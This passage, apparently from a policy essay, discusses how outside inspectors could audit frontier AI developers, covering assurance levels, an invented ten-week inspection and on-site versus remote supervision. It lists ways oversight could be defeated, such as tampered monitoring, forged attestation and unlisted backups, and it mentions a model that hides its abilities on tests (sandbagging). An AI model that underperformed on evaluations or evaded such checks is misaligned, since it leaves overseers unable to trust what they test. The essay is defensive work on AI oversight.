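|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
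| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Long-running concealment, undeclared training | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
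| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, visits at short notice, several separate audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors can see and how much deception they account for. An AAL-1 audit can be entirely remote. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first audits at that level, relied on documents and conversations. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. This should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving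 them. AAL-4 is the first level that explicitly requires inspections of physical facilities.

AAL-4 is meant to convince even a rival. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety. They call AAL-4 infeasible today, and AAL-3 at least very difficult. AAL-4 would need tamper-evident logging across all of a company's infrastructure, using software mathematically proven correct. It would also need ways to check the hardware for tampering, and several audit teams that do not depend on the same tools or suppliers. Auditors would have to account for the company's computing power, which is hard to do well. Another obstacle is that few people are qualified to do this work.

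Late 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-4. One way to verify computing use is to build chips that securely count their own operations. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop these chips, and another four years to get enough of them into use. AAL-4 may be possible without them, but if it needs them, it is unlikely before the early 2030s.

### An invented inspection

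Suppose six inspectors have ten weeks to examine a developer that makes all five kinds of claim. The developer has agreed to give them read-only access to its logs and accept visits at 48 hours' notice. The inspectors aim for roughly AAL-2, so a method is adequate if it would catch mistakes, carelessness and crude concealment. The table shows their plan.

| Claim | Cheapest adequate method | Evidence it yields | Deception that would defeat it | Finding that should trigger a visit |
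|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons | Remote tests, including fine-tuning | Scores with and without safeguards | A model that hides its ability even after fine-tuning | A big jump in the score after fine-tuning |
| Customers get the model that the inspectors tested | Remote attestation of the public servers | Hashes that match the tested version | Forged reports, using keys taken from the developer's own chips | A mismatch that no recorded update explains |
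| Staff review every serious alarm within a day | Remote sampling of logs, and private video interviews | Alarms matched to reviews | Reviews that staff wrote later, or alarms that never reached the log | A missing review, odd timing or an unlisted message channel |
| No single employee can copy the weights | Remote check of accounts and logs, then a short visit | Permissions, transfer records, the state of the server rooms | A backup that is on no list | A short visit is already planned; an unlisted copy should extend it |
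| The developer has declared every large training run | A chip count on site, compared with outside records | An upper limit on hidden training at the known sites | Exaggerated figures for declared jobs, or a secret site | The count is already planned; a large unexplained gap should prompt a second one |

The inspectors begin with the biological questions. A version of the model without safeguards gets 31% of them right, well below the 60% that the inspectors consider dangerous. They then fine-tune it on 50 correct answers to other questions, and its score rises to 64%. The developer's claim has therefore failed a test that required no travel. But the inspectors also want to know whether somebody trained the model to do badly on these tests. They could find out from the training data, which is among the developer's most closely guarded secrets, so two of them spend two days reading it in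 a supervised room.

The second claim holds up better. The hashes from most public servers match the tested version, but 3% of the servers report a different safety filter. The developer's log shows that it began installing a new filter that morning. The inspectors repeat their filter tests on the new version without visiting the site. They will have to keep checking, because the developer may change the filter again.

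For the third claim, the inspectors draw 300 alarms at random from the 6,000 in the log. Every alarm has a review, but one employee's account closed 41 of them within two minutes. The developer may have a tool for closing duplicates in bulk, or someone may have filled in the reviews just before the inspection, much as workers at Intas filled in identical defect counts. Two inspectors give 48 hours' notice and spend two weeks with the team that handles the alarms.

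As a precedent for this kind of visit, Charnock and colleagues report that METR's examination of Anthropic's monitoring took one person three weeks and uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The visitors in the invented case should also stage some harmless misbehaviour by an agent to see whether an alarm sounds, because sampling the log cannot reveal alarms that never sounded.

The last two claims need a planned visit because each depends partly on physical facts. For example, four inspectors might spend three days at the developer's data centre, counting chips, checking who can enter the rooms that hold the weights, and looking for storage devices missing from the inventory. While they are there, a colleague in the office finds a payment to a cloud company that the developer did not list. The inspectors should then ask the cloud company for its records, since another visit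 to the developer would not show what the rented chips were used for. Even if all the figures agree, the inspectors should limit their conclusion to the sites and suppliers they know about. Brundage and colleagues do not expect auditors to detect undeclared training runs reliably below AAL-3.

The three visits take 36 working days (4 for the training data, 20 for the alarms and 12 for the data centre), or 12% of the 300 days available. An inspector who worked entirely on site would spend far more time in the developer's offices doing work that could be done remotely.

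Inspectors should also make some visits at random, rather than rely only on triggers. If every visit has a trigger, a developer that knows the triggers can avoid them, and staff can infer from each visit that the inspectors suspect something. Random visits reveal nothing about what the inspectors have found. If the inspectors roll a die each month and visit whenever it shows a six, they will average two visits a year, and the developer will have an 89% chance of at least one visit in a given year.

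If the developer refuses a visit without a good reason, the inspectors should count that against it. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for any refusal of access, as in financial auditing. They also recommend that a neutral body settle disputes, because some refusals are reasonable.

The claims also need checking at different intervals. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model fades fastest, because models and ways of misusing them change quickly. Assurance about logging and access controls lasts longer, and assurance about who makes decisions lasts longest. Inspectors might therefore test every major release, sample the alarms each quarter and visit the data centre once a year. Charnock and colleagues say that Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual audit of large developers. An annual audit is too infrequent for claims about a model that changes every few weeks.

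### How far the drug comparison holds

Drug inspectors learned to be wary of evidence chosen by the company they were inspecting. AI inspectors have the same reason for caution, as METR found when OpenAI's first set of transcripts turned out to be incomplete.

Time to prepare is probably even more useful to a dishonest AI developer than to a drug factory. Ranbaxy's staff reportedly fabricated records overnight. A developer could have its models write thousands of plausible review notes in much less time. But inspectors of AI developers also have a better defence, because a hash can reveal changes to a log's old entries, while paper forms have no similar safeguard.

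Theft is a bigger concern when inspecting AI developers than drug makers. Someone who steals a drug recipe still needs a factory to make the drug, but stolen model weights are ready to run. An AI inspection could therefore itself let someone steal a dangerous product, a worry drug regulators have rarely had. This can be a reason to inspect on site rather than remotely.

AI inspectors also learn more from testing the product than drug inspectors do. A laboratory can show that one tablet is sound, but the next batch may come from a dirty machine, so drug regulators have to inspect the factory as well. A test of one copy of a model's weights applies to every exact copy, as long as the filters, prompts and tools are also the same. Inspectors therefore have much less reason to visit a site to check claims about what a model can do.

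Travel is a much weaker reason to avoid on-site inspections for AI developers than for drug factories. The FDA had about 4,200 drug factories to cover in fiscal 2019, while *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, counts only three to six American companies at the frontier. The essay notes that in 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank groups. The same staffing for six AI developers would take 90 to 120 people and, at an assumed $250,000 per person, cost $22.5 million to $30 million a year. That is two to three times the budget of the American government's AI testing center, but small compared with what the developers spend. Banks usually pay for their own supervision through fees, and AI developers could do the same.

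For developers abroad, the obstacle is more likely to be permission than travel. An American inspectorate could afford flights to Beijing, but the Chinese government might not let the inspectors into a data centre.

### Remote-first inspection or a permanent presence

The main reason to work remotely first is that AI systems change quickly. A visit in March provides no evidence about a filter that the company installs in April. An inspector with permanent read-only access could see the change the same day, and continuous inspection is hard for the company to rehearse for. Remote work also makes it easier to use specialists. An expert on viruses might be needed for only two days, and could work from home.

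Bank supervision offers some support for this view. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that financial supervisors can do almost all of their work remotely. British regulators tend not to station staff permanently in banks, although the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency does. According to the essay, AI supervision would probably be similar, except that white-box tests should probably take place in the company's offices for security. The essay also warns of "cultural" capture, in which supervisors come to share the values of the people they meet every day. Remote inspectors would have less contact with company staff.

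Remote-first inspection works well only if the developer gives remote inspectors as much access as it would give them on site. Developers are unlikely to do this for their most sensitive systems because they fear hackers. Some evidence is also never recorded on a computer. Financial firms forbid staff to discuss work on private email so that supervisors can read their messages, but two colleagues can still talk privately in person.

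Supporters of a permanent presence can point to nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at the plants. Charnock and colleagues also want embedded assessments to be continuous, with public reports at least every quarter, and would require the developer to give a reason for refusing any request. Someone who knows how a company normally works is more likely to notice when something is missing, and can ask about it the same day.

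Resident inspectors could also respond faster after an incident. METR's team needed three visits to get adequate data from OpenAI, but a resident who already knew the systems might have asked for it on the first day.

The findings at Anthropic give only limited support for keeping an inspector on site permanently, because the same person might have found the same flaws from home with the same access. Nobody has yet compared on-site and remote inspection in this way.

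Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has nevertheless committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. These arrangements could provide the missing evidence if the evaluators record which findings required them to be on site.

Capture is the main risk of a permanent presence. Moving inspectors to a different company every year or two would reduce it, but would also waste much of what they had learned. An inspectorate could instead keep two or three inspectors at each developer and have their conclusions reviewed by off-site colleagues who never work with the developer's staff. Those colleagues would need their own access to the logs. Otherwise they would have to trust the resident inspectors, much as the Japanese observers had to trust the regulator inside the factory.
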